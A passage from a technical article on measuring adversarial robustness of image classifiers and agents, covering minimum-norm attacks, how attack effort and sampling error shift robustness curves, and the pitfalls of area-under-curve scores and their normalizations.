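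At the end, the attack returns the smallest perturbation it saved. In FMN, once the attack has found a first error, the radius changes by a rate γ:

after a success: ε ← min( ε · (1 − γ), size of the best perturbation so far )

after a failure: ε ← ε · (1 + γ)

Suppose the margin is 2.0 and, under the linear estimate, each level of change can lower it by at most 0.2. The first radius is then ten levels. If the attack succeeds there and γ is 10%, the radius shrinks to 9. Another success shrinks it to 8.1, where the attack fails, so the radius expands to 8.9 and the attack succeeds again. With a constant γ, the radius would keep jumping across the boundary. FMN and APGDmin therefore reduce γ along a cosine curve, so that the radius settles close to the boundary.

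Because of these jumps, the last image in a run may be worse than an earlier one, or not adversarial at all. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found that many implementations still return the last image. Their framework for comparing attacks, *AttackBench*, saves the best image from the run instead.

An attack can also settle at a point on the boundary that isn't the nearest one. The nearest point may lie in a direction the gradient doesn't indicate, and small adjustments to the radius won't lead there. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran their attacks from several random starting points and also steered them towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, though an error in any class still counted. Each run had 500 steps, and they recorded the best distance after every ten queries, so one long run also shows what a shorter one would have found.

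### Why more computation can only lower the curve

The measured curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy at every budget, because no attack can find a perturbation smaller than the smallest one that exists. If running the attack longer finds a smaller perturbation for an image, that image stops counting as robust at a smaller budget and the curve moves down. Otherwise the curve stays the same.

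One ImageNet model had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the reference ℓ2 budget of 3.0. Scionis and colleagues' set of minimum-norm attacks lowered this to 16.8% with 4,000 queries per image, 15.7% with 8,000 and 15.5% with 12,000. Each larger run extended the smaller one and kept its results, so the measured robust accuracy could not rise. If the runs were separate, the longer one could give a higher figure because of worse random starts.

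Additional queries can lower a measured robustness curve but never raise it, so an evaluator can reject a weak model early. Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞. C6, from Gowal and colleagues, is the established defence and has already been tested with 12,000 queries per image. C9, which Maini and colleagues trained against three norms, is the new candidate. After 4,000 queries per image, C9's curve is already below C6's at every perturbation budget. At 8/255, C9 scores 36.0% and C6 scores 66.7%. The evaluator can therefore reject C9 without running the remaining 8,000 queries.

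The shortcut works only for rejection. If C9 had been ahead after 4,000 queries, the evaluator would have had to continue, since the lead might have come from the weaker test. Overlapping curves also require the full run.

Scionis and colleagues' claim that no additional query can reverse the rejection is true only of queries spent on C9. C6's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it. The comparison therefore shows only that C9 can't beat C6's measured result. Showing that C9 is truly less robust would require a proven lower bound for C6. A reversal is very unlikely here, because the gap is over 30 points and C6 scores 66.5% under AutoAttack, but the distinction could matter for two close models.

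The verdict also applies to only one norm. In ℓ2 at 0.5, C9 again scores lower than C6 (58.9% against 62.7%), but the area under C9's curve is larger, so it must score higher at some other budgets. Early rejection would therefore not be justified in ℓ2.

### Spotting a faulty test

A high curve may mean a robust model or a weak attack. But some shapes are possible only if the attack has failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking for two of them.

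A robustness curve that rises as the perturbation budget grows shows that the attack missed some errors. If a model's robust accuracy is 40% at 8/255 and 45% at 12/255, the attack at 12/255 missed errors that it could have reused from the smaller budget. This check works only for fixed-budget attacks, because a curve computed from a list of minimal distances can't rise, however bad the attack was.

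The second sign of a weak attack is a curve that levels off well above zero. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The model must then give them all the same label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. If the measured curve is still at 30%, the attack has missed adversarial examples. High accuracy is seriously doubtful at much smaller budgets too, since changes of 0.2 already make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. On MNIST, at least half of the digits are less than 9 away in ℓ2 distance from a digit of another class, so a claimed median adversarial distance above 9 isn't credible.

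A curve that reaches zero may still greatly overstate robustness at intermediate budgets, because almost any attack, even a poor one, works at a large enough budget. So it also helps to compare different attacks on the same images. If an attack without access to gradients finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses, the model is probably masking useful gradients.

Software faults are common enough to make these checks worthwhile. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attack implementations against nine networks. They scored each attack by how close its curves came to the lowest curves obtained by combining all the attacks, with 100% as the best possible score. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. An evaluator using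 the second library would have obtained a curve that was much too high, despite running an attack with a good reputation.

### Sampling error

The curve also depends on which images are in the test. With N images drawn at random, the standard error of robust accuracy at one budget is

√( ρ(1 − ρ) / N )

With the 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.6 percentage points at 50% accuracy, 0.9 at 90% and 0.7 at 5%. A 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 50% therefore extends about three points in each direction. With 10,000 images, it would extend about one point.

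The same images supply every point on the curve, so the errors at different budgets are related. A sample with too many easy images raises a long stretch of the curve at once. Because the curve is the complement of a distribution function, a standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a band for all budgets together:

√( ln(2/0.05) / 2N )

For 1,000 images the band is 4.3 points on either side, and in at least 95% of samples it contains the whole curve.

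Testing two models on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because only the images on which they differ affect the result. Suppose that, at some budget, model A withstands the attack on 40 of 1,000 images where B fails, and B withstands it on 20 where A fails. A leads by two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. If the models had been tested on separate samples of 1,000 images and scored around 60%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

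Testing on more images reduces the sampling error, which can make the curve too high or too low, but it doesn't correct the error from a weak attack, which always makes the curve too high.

### The same budget with more attack effort

A larger perturbation budget moves the result along the curve, while more attack effort at the same budget pushes the measured curve down.

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how large the second effect can be. They use "budget" to mean attack effort, measured in PGD steps. They took 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple linear classifier on top of each for 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked every model on the same 994 images, with a fixed ℓ2 limit of 0.25 on perturbation size, and counted how many initially correct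 predictions survived.

Increasing the number of PGD steps from ten to 200 lowered survival from 60.1% to 8.4% for the encoder ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Across the 42 encoders, the rank correlation between survival at ten steps and the drop from ten to 200 steps was −0.006, so the ten-step score was practically useless for predicting how much survival would fall under the longer attack.

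Other information from the same short test did give a warning. For each image, Huang and colleagues use four quantities, all based on the margin between the true class and its closest competitor on the unaltered image:

- M, the margin before the attack.
- L, the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts within the budget. For an ℓp budget it is ε times the dual norm of the gradient.
- D₁, the fall that a one-step attack actually achieves.
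- Dₖ, the fall that PGD with k steps achieves. The one-step result counts as a candidate here, so Dₖ is never smaller than D₁.

Dividing by L gives three coordinates, which make networks with differently scaled logits comparable:

slack λ = M / L

shortfall κ = (L − D₁) / L

drift rₖ = (Dₖ − D₁) / L

Drift is the extra damage that PGD does beyond the one-step attack, divided by the damage predicted from the gradient. The margin left after the attack is M − Dₖ, which equals L · (λ + κ − 1 − rₖ). The predicted class stays the same if the bracketed term is positive.

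Suppose an image has M = 3, L = 2 and D₁ = 1.2, and ten steps of PGD lower its margin by 2.4. Slack is 1.5, shortfall 0.4 and drift 0.6, so the bracket is 0.3 and the prediction holds. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, drift rises to 1.0, the bracket becomes −0.1 and the prediction fails. Slack and shortfall depend only on the original image and the one-step attack, so only drift can change between ten steps and 200.

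This explains why drift matters at the end of the long attack, but not why drift after ten steps should predict the rest. The likely reason is geometric. If the margin falls almost linearly, the first step does most of the damage and later steps add little. High drift means that PGD has turned away from the initial direction and done much more damage than the first step, so further steps will probably add more. In 600 saved perturbations, drift closely tracked the damage that came from moving at right angles to the initial direction. In a subset of 20 encoders, those with higher drift at ten steps tended to gain more drift by step 200, with a rank correlation of +0.884.

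Across all 42 encoders, the median drift at ten steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later loss of survival. Drift is the gap between PGD and the one-step attack divided by L. Without scaling, the same gap had a correlation of only +0.580, and dividing it by the original margin instead gave +0.488.

The survival rate misses this because high shortfall can cancel high drift. If two images have equal slack and L, one with zero shortfall and zero drift has the same remaining margin as one with 0.8 of each. Huang and colleagues compared such images in one encoder, choosing ones with similar slack and nearly equal shortfall and drift. They found that 91.7% of predictions survived 200 steps when both values were low, but only 33.3% did when both were high.

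Drift could help decide which models to test thoroughly when there isn't time to test them all. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points between ten and 200 steps. The 11 encoders with the highest drift were all among those 17, while the 11 with the highest survival rate included only five of them, about as many as a random choice would.

The size of the correlation is uncertain because many of the encoders are closely related. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of encoders, the 95% interval ran from +0.42 to +0.95. However, the correlation was +0.882 in a separate set of 11 encoders and +0.819 under ℓ∞ attacks. Drift also remained informative with Auto-PGD, so the result isn't specific to PGD's fixed step size.

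It is less clear how much this matters for the adversarially trained models on leaderboards. Four robust encoders in the study lost no accuracy when the attack went from ten steps to 200. But the perturbation budget was small for them, and their slack was much higher than that of ordinary encoders with the same architecture, so few of their images were near the boundary. At 8/255, Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model did lose about four points of accuracy when PGD went from seven steps to twenty.

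*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests checking any model by doubling the number of attack steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. It also notes that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. However, steps are not always a fair unit for comparing attacks. One attack may use two queries per step while another restarts or tunes itself internally, so Cinà and colleagues instead limit the total number of forward and backward passes.

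## Averages over budgets: the area under the curve

A leaderboard needs one number per model, and the usual way to get one from a robustness curve is to measure the area under it. With accuracy written as a fraction, the area up to an upper limit T, the largest budget included, is

A(T) = ∫₀ᵀ ρ(ε) dε

Scionis and colleagues call this area AUREC, and Cinà and colleagues call it AUSEC. The area has the same unit as the budget, for example levels out of 255.

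### The area as an average distance

A single image counts as robust at every budget below its minimal adversarial distance d and at none from d upwards. Its contribution to the area is therefore the length of the stretch from zero to d, or from zero to T if d is larger than T:

∫₀ᵀ 1[ d > ε ] dε = min(d, T)

Averaging over the N test images gives

A(T) = (1/N) · Σᵢ min(dᵢ, T)

For the ten distances used earlier (0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12), the area under the curve up to 12 is their mean, 4.7. With an upper limit of 8, the 9 and the 12 count as 8, and the area is 4.2. If the upper limit T is at least as large as the largest distance, no distance is reduced, so the area is the mean minimal adversarial distance.

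Cinà and colleagues note that papers on minimum-norm attacks usually report the mean or median distance. The mean equals the full area under the curve if misclassified images count as zero, so these papers had often reported an area without calling it one. Doubling the distances above the median raises the mean but leaves the median unchanged.

An upper limit is also useful when an attack fails. If the attack finds no adversarial example for an image, that image has no measured distance, so the mean over all images is undefined. With an upper limit, the image's distance counts as T.

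The area is an average over images, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the values min(d, T) divided by √N. If the distances of 1,000 images are spread evenly between zero and T, the standard error of A(T)/T is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a robust accuracy of 50% at a single budget.

Averaging does not reduce the error from a weak attack in the same way, because every overestimated distance below the limit adds to the area. Scionis and colleagues use this to compare attacks on the same model, where the attack with the smallest area is the strongest.

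### Weighting the budgets

The plain area treats every budget up to T alike. A weight function w, which is never negative, lets some budgets count for more than others:

S = ∫₀ᵀ w(ε) ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) · Σᵢ W( min(dᵢ, T) ), where W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(ε) dε

The derivation is the same as before, except that each image contributes the total weight of the budgets below its distance. With a constant weight of 1, W(t) is t and the score is the unweighted area under the curve. An average that starts at a budget above zero gives no weight to smaller budgets.

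Robust accuracy at a single budget, as reported on a fixed-budget leaderboard, is the extreme case of weighting, with all the weight on that budget. W then jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and the score is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget.

If the weights add up to 1, the score is the expected robust accuracy against an attacker who draws a budget at random according to w. Dividing the plain area by T amounts to assuming that every budget up to T is equally likely.

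### When the weights decide the order

Suppose model A's curve is never below model B's. The difference between their scores is

S_A − S_B = ∫₀ᵀ w(ε) · [ρ_A(ε) − ρ_B(ε)] dε

Both factors are zero or positive at every budget, so the difference can't be negative, and A scores at least as high as B under every non-negative weighting. Economists call this relation between distributions first-order stochastic dominance. When both models have the same number of test images, an evaluator can check for it by sorting each model's distances. A's curve is never below B's exactly when A's smallest distance is at least as large as B's smallest, A's second smallest is at least as large as B's second smallest, and so on.

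If the curves cross, A leads at some budgets and B at others. Each lead covers at least a short interval, because a measured curve is flat between one distance and the next. An evaluator can therefore rank either A or B first by putting all the weight on an interval where that one leads.

This happens easily. In a small example with five images, model A has minimal distances of 0, 9, 9, 10 and 10 levels out of 255, and model B has 0, 3, 6, 16 and 20.

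| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 8 | 80% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 12 | 0% | 40% |
| Median distance | 9 | 6 |
| Area up to 8 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Area up to 16 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Full area (mean distance) | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Area up to 16, with weights falling from 1 to 0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Both models get one image wrong from the start. A leads between budgets of 3 and 9, and B leads from 10 to 20. By a budget of 9, the area under A's curve is 1.8 larger than the area under B's. From 10 onwards, B gains 0.4 for every additional level, so it needs another 4.5 levels to catch up. B therefore has the larger area only when the upper limit is above 14.5, which is well above the budget at which the curves cross.

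The last row covers the same budgets as the area up to 16, but its weight falls linearly from 1 at zero to 0 at 16, which is enough to rank A above B again. Both rankings are valid, since A resists small changes better and B resists large ones better. An area only sets how much robustness to small changes makes up for a given lack of robustness to large ones.

Some published comparisons don't depend on the weights. *TAME* (2026) describes a defence for vision-language models, which process images and text together. The defence adapts the model's prompt to each image at test time. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy under attack with one and with four adaptation steps was:

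| Budget | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| 2/255 | 40.6% | 45.1% |
| 4/255 | 18.3% | 28.8% |

Four steps are better at all three budgets, so they have the better average however the budgets are weighted. Depending on the weights, the improvement ranges from 1.5 points if only 1/255 counts to 10.5 points if only 4/255 does. The larger gains warrant some caution, because RobustBench excludes models that solve an optimization problem for each input.

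### Dividing by the range and by clean accuracy

Researchers often normalize the area to make it easier to interpret or compare. Dividing by the length of the range gives the average robust accuracy over that range. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva et al., 2026) uses this average and calls it AURAC. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) also divides by the accuracy at the smallest budget in the range, which is normally clean accuracy. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) studies agents that control robots and other simulated bodies, and divides by a fixed maximum task score.

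| Version | Formula | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain area | ∫ ρ(ε) dε from 0 to T | Scionis and colleagues, Cinà and colleagues |
| Divided by the range | 1/(ε₁ − ε₀) · ∫ ρ(ε) dε from ε₀ to ε₁ | Cairns and colleagues |
| Divided by range and starting accuracy | 1/(ρ(ε₀)(ε₁ − ε₀)) · ∫ ρ(ε) dε from ε₀ to ε₁ | Kunhardt and colleagues |
| Divided by range and a fixed maximum C | 1/(C(ε₁ − ε₀)) · ∫ R(ε) dε from ε₀ to ε₁, with R the task score | Zhang and colleagues |

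If all models share the same range, dividing the area by it doesn't change their ranking, but dividing by a different range for each model can. In the example above, A's curve reaches zero at 10 and B's at 20. Their full areas are 7.6 and 9.0, but dividing each by its own range gives 0.76 for A and 0.45 for B. Scionis and colleagues integrate up to a limit that depends on the model: the budget at which their strongest combination of attacks leaves no image robust. This isn't a problem for them because they use the area to compare attacks on the same model.

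Dividing by clean accuracy is a bigger change. Kunhardt and colleagues did this to compare networks trained on different datasets. With the same architecture and training method, one of their networks reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST and another about 80% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network could have had the larger area merely because its curve started higher. Their score R is the average fraction of its clean accuracy that a model keeps over the range, so it equals 1 if accuracy doesn't fall.

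Cinà and colleagues similarly point out that the areas under the curves of models with different clean accuracy are not directly comparable, because a model with higher clean accuracy has more area to lose.

However, the division can reward a model for making mistakes. Suppose model C classifies ten images correctly, five of them with a distance of 4 and five with a distance of 10. Model D gets the first five wrong and has a distance of 10 on the other five. With an upper limit of 10:

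| | Clean accuracy | Area | Area ÷ range | Area ÷ range and clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 100% | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model D | 50% | 5.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

D is no more accurate than C at any budget, yet it gets a perfect score. Making C misclassify its five least robust images would turn it into D and raise its score from 0.70 to 1.

The distance identity explains why. If the model classifies n of N images correctly, clean accuracy is n/N, and the misclassified images add nothing to the sum of distances. Dividing the area by n/N therefore gives

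A(T) / ρ(0) = (1/n) · Σ min(dᵢ, T), summed over correctly classified images only

The normalized area is the average distance of the images that the model gets right. Misclassifying the images with the smallest distances can therefore raise a model's average. No non-negative weighting of budgets can produce such a result, since each one ranks C at least as high as D.

The same effect appears in a comparison of two vision-language models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs. The attacker could change the photographs but not the questions. Accuracy at five of the budgets, and on unaltered images, was:

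| Budget (levels) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

LLaVA is more accurate than Llama at every budget. Joining the points with straight lines gives LLaVA an average accuracy of 66.2% over the full range, against 35.5% for Llama. After dividing by clean accuracy, Llama leads by 0.83 to 0.76, because its clean accuracy is lower and it loses a smaller share of it on average. If the range ends at 16 levels, LLaVA leads even after the division, by 0.91 to 0.82.

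These numbers illustrate the arithmetic better than they describe the two models. Meta had reported 75.2% for Llama on the full dataset, and the gap between that figure and the one here probably comes from details such as prompt formatting. Llama's accuracy also rises between 8 and 128 levels, a sign that the attack failed to find some errors. LLaVA still answers half of the questions correctly at 255 levels, where the attacker is allowed to replace the whole photograph.

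Kunhardt and colleagues mention that their score is also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. A model that guesses gets 50% on a task with two equally common classes but only 10% on a task with ten, so the ratio to clean accuracy means different things for the two tasks. All their datasets had ten classes, so this didn't affect their results.

The plain area is the better basis for ranking two models that perform the same task. It measures how often a model is right under attack, and a misclassified image should count against a model whether or not an attacker was involved. The normalized area measures how much of its clean accuracy a model keeps, which is a reasonable comparison when the tasks differ. It needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because a model that is rarely right can still have a high normalized area.

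### Computing the area from a grid of budgets

With a list of distances from a minimum-norm attack, the area is a simple mean. With fixed-budget attacks, evaluators usually apply the trapezoid rule, which joins the measured points with straight lines:

A ≈ Σₖ (ρₖ + ρₖ₊₁)/2 · (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ)

The approximation can be poor when the curve falls steeply between two points. For models A and B above, the true areas up to 16 are 7.6 and 8.2, so B is ahead. The trapezoid rule gives:

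| Budgets tested | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 16 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 0, 2, 4, ..., 16 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Exact | 7.6 | 8.2 |

With a spacing of eight or four levels, the wrong model ranks first. A's curve drops from 80% to zero between budgets of 8 and 10, but on the coarse grid, linear interpolation replaces this drop with a gradual decline that reaches zero at 16.

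The trapezoid rule's error is limited because the true curve stays between the measured values at neighbouring budgets, and the rule takes the midpoint of these two extremes. With evenly spaced budgets, the error is at most half the spacing times the total fall in accuracy. For A on the coarsest grid, this limit is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 levels, and the actual error is 2.0.

Curves from thousands of images are smoother than those of a five-image example, but trained networks can still show steep falls. Durgule's network trained at 0.1 lost most of its accuracy between budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The trapezoid rule gives an average of about 60% from its accuracies at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, but given only those three measurements, the true average could be anywhere from 41% to 79%. Measuring accuracy at a few more budgets between 0.1 and 0.2 would narrow that range considerably.

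Applied to the five CIFAR-10 networks of Risse and colleagues, the trapezoid rule gives these average accuracies between 1/255 and 8/255 for the four robust ones:

- 41% for the network with the provable loss bound
- 36% for margins combined with adversarial training
- 32% for adversarial training alone
- 25% for the two-norm margin

Adversarial training ranked third on average and at 4/255, but first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, the two ends of the range.

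The budgets need not be evenly spaced. Kunhardt and colleagues tested nine, at 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and then every 0.05 up to 0.3. The closer spacing at small budgets is sensible, since the accuracy of undefended networks falls fastest there. The trapezoid rule corrects for the uneven spacing by weighting each point in proportion to the gaps on either side, so the four budgets up to 0.05 receive a quarter of the total weight. A simple average of the nine accuracies would have given those four 44%, and the score would have favoured models that are accurate at small budgets.

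### What the choice of attack does to an area

Kunhardt and colleagues trained 20 networks per dataset for each of three architectures. The networks they compared across datasets started from the same random weights. Networks trained on MNIST were more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10. The difference could have come from the images or from the task, so they also blended each digit with a photograph and trained networks to recognize either the digit or the object in the photograph. They concluded that both the images and the task affect robustness.

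They ran only FGSM, the one-step attack, arguing that they didn't need a stronger one because they weren't proposing a defence. This is a weakness because the area then also measures how well a single gradient step works on each kind of network. Some of their CIFAR-10 curves even rise at large budgets, which a true robustness curve can't do.

Cairns and colleagues found that AURAC can differ greatly between attacks. They studied Fuzzy ARTMAP, a type of neural network that trains on each example only once and sorts the examples into explicit categories. On USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, a normally trained version had an AURAC of 72.0% under FGSM and 18.6% under PGD with 20 steps.

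The choice of attack also changed which training method looked best. One method trains the network on images attacked in advance using an earlier version of the network. On USPS, it had the highest AURAC of seven methods (63.8%) under attacks transferred from a different network, but the lowest (12.6%) under attacks aimed directly at the finished network.

### A single budget and an average side by side

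Cairns and colleagues report both accuracy at a budget of 0.30 and AURAC over seven budgets from 0.05 to 0.35. These are the results on USPS for three of their training methods, under the direct attack:

| Training | Accuracy at 0.30 | AURAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 21.7% |
| Online adversarial training | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Two-stage selective training | 5.4% | 28.2% |

Online adversarial training attacks the current network after each example and trains it on the result. The two-stage method trains only on attacked images that fool the network, with budgets of up to 0.15 in the first stage and up to 0.35 in the second. The online method scores twice as high at a budget of 0.30, but the two-stage method has the better average across budgets. Both gaps are larger than the variation between the three runs of each method.

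The curves apparently cross near 0.25, where a variant that behaved almost exactly like the online method tied with the two-stage method at 11.7%. The two-stage method's better average must therefore come from smaller budgets. The better choice of method depends on whether changes of 0.30 are a real concern.

In other cases, a single budget is uninformative. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training and training on images attacked in advance score 0.9% and 1.1% at a budget of 0.30, where both curves have nearly reached zero. Their AURACs are 24.4% and 14.9%, because the two methods differ widely at smaller budgets.

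The smallest budget in this AURAC is 0.05, or almost 13/255, which is larger than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Resisting only smaller changes therefore does not raise the score.

It is also implicitly divided by clean accuracy, because Cairns and colleagues attacked only 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly. They also provide a second set of figures multiplied by clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, this reverses the order of two methods, from 34.8% and 34.7% to 28.2% and 28.8%. Such a small gap could be due to chance. The two-stage method stays first on all four datasets under the direct attack, so the main result doesn't depend on the division.

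### Control tasks and certified methods

The area also works for systems that aren't classifiers, as long as some measure of performance falls as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that choose actions using a world model, a learned simulation of their surroundings. The attacker changes each pixel of the agent's camera images by up to ε. In place of robust accuracy, they measured the success rate in MetaWorld, where a robot arm does jobs like pressing a button or opening a window, and a score of up to 1,000 in the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies balance, walk or reach for targets.

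The benchmark covers four agents from one family, called Dreamer, and ten tasks from each collection. The attacks pursue five different aims. Some try to change the agent's choice of actions, while others try to make it underestimate how well it is doing or corrupt its internal picture of the world. Each runs both as a one-step and as a ten-step attack. The scores for two of the agents, averaged over all attacks and a test with random noise, were:

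| Agent | MetaWorld | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 0.612 | 0.452 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.590 | 0.406 |

R2-Dreamer had the best average of the four agents in both collections. Zhang and colleagues call the score "clean-normalized", but they divide by a constant (1 for MetaWorld and 1,000 for the control suite) rather than by each agent's own clean performance. The score is therefore the area under the curve divided by the range, and an agent that performs poorly without an attack still gets a lower score. The distinction hardly matters here, because dividing by clean performance (929 and 903 in the control suite) gives about 0.49 and 0.45, in the same order.

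Including random noise in the average matters more, because noise does far less damage than an attack. Both agents score above 0.87 on it in MetaWorld. Excluding it lowers their MetaWorld averages to 0.56 and 0.52 and widens the gap between them from 0.022 to 0.038. Averaging over the five aims also makes the agents look more robust, since a real attacker would choose whichever aim works best. Attacks on the agent's estimate of how well it will do caused the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and attacks that made its actions more random did so in 28.

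The link to minimal distances doesn't fully hold for such tasks. A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, but an agent's score can decline gradually, with no single distance at which the agent fails. In that case, the area is only an average score over budgets.

Zhang and colleagues also varied when the attacker acts, using four tasks from the control suite. R2-Dreamer averaged 0.581 when the attacker altered every frame, 0.749 when it altered only the first half of the episode and 0.808 when it altered only the second half. Early attacks do more harm because the agent carries its mistaken beliefs forward. For this comparison, the researchers recomputed the every-frame average on the same tasks and the same four budgets, from 0 to 0.12, as the other two, because areas over different ranges are not comparable.

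Certified methods also use areas. With certified radii in place of the distances d, the area under the certified accuracy curve is the average certified radius, where misclassified inputs count as zero.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses the area to tune methods before comparing them. The methods predict an angle and add random noise to the input, and more noise tends to help at large radii and hurt at small ones. One way the study chooses each method's noise level is by maximizing the area under its certified curve. That level then stays fixed for all radii, since otherwise a single curve could combine results from systems with different amounts of noise. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, the new method had 95% certified accuracy, compared with 39% and 2% for two alternatives.

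## Which budgets and which inputs an average favors

The area under a robustness curve depends on the upper limit T, which sets the largest perturbation that counts. It also depends on the decision to add up distances, which lets very high robustness on some images make up for none on others.

### Perturbations that change the true label

Robust accuracy scores a model's answers against the original labels, even at budgets large enough for a perturbation to change the correct label. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5, a model that still answers "3" is wrong, but robust accuracy counts the answer as correct.

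Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance adversarial example. For each image x, they define the size of the smallest change that gives it a new label in people's eyes:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people give x + δ a different label from x }

If people change their label for x at a perturbation of size ε*(x), a classifier that always agrees with them has a minimal adversarial distance d(x) of at most ε*(x). A model with a larger d(x) gets some of the relabelled images wrong, yet these errors increase the area under its curve. Suppose people begin to see a 3 as a 5 once a change reaches 60 levels. A model that keeps answering "3" up to 90 levels adds 90 to its sum of distances, while a model that always agrees with people adds at most 60. An upper limit of 60 levels or less on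 the budget would remove this advantage.

No one can compute ε*(x) directly, because it depends on human judgement of every possible change. Researchers have estimated it by measuring the distances between images of different classes and by asking people to label altered images.

### Limits from distances between classes

No classifier can be fully robust once the perturbation budget reaches half the smallest distance between classes, because an attacker can then reach the midpoint of the closest pair from either image. Risse and colleagues put the critical budget higher, at about the full distance, which is 0.27 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. With a budget that large, an attacker can turn one image of the pair into the other, so a classifier that is robust for the first must misclassify the second even without an attack.

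Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can in principle be right at every budget below r by picking the class with the nearest possible image. To check that a neural network could represent such a classifier, they trained one with access to the test images, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

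Half the smallest distance between classes, in ℓ∞, gives these limits:

| Dataset | Risse and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.18 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.135 | 0.106 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | – | 0.090 |
| Street-view house numbers | – | 0.047 |
| German traffic signs | 0.035 | – |

The limits in the right-hand column are lower because Yang and colleagues compared more images, including all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of a sample of 10,000. Adding images can reduce the distance between the closest pair but can't increase it, so the limits would probably fall further with more data. A few faulty images can also determine the limit. The house-number dataset contains one picture twice with different labels, which would make the limit zero, and Yang and colleagues removed it before measuring.

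Some published averages include budgets above these limits. Kunhardt and colleagues averaged over budgets up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and almost two thirds of that range is above the limit of 0.106. Durgule's largest budget on Fashion-MNIST, 0.2, is slightly above the limit of 0.18. These scores are still informative, because a model has to fail only on images that have a close neighbour in another class. In the CIFAR-10 sample of Risse and colleagues, the most isolated image is 0.70 from its nearest neighbour in another class.

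### Limits from human judgement

An attacker can make pictures that aren't in any dataset, so distances within a dataset can overstate the limit. This is especially likely on MNIST, because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, and two digits of different classes nearly always have a pixel that is almost black in one and almost white in the other. Risse and colleagues therefore consider robustness at 0.3 a reasonable expectation for MNIST.

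Tramèr and colleagues found that people often see a different digit at that budget. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. The label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one:

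| Budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a model can have a high certified score because its predictions stay the same under these changes. One certified defence has a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at that budget. On the digits altered by the program, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On those altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it is based on the original labels being right.

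Lowering the maximum budget keeps relabelled images out of the score, but it doesn't change what a model has learned. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of budgets, and those trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often about relabelled digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often on these digits than an undefended network did.

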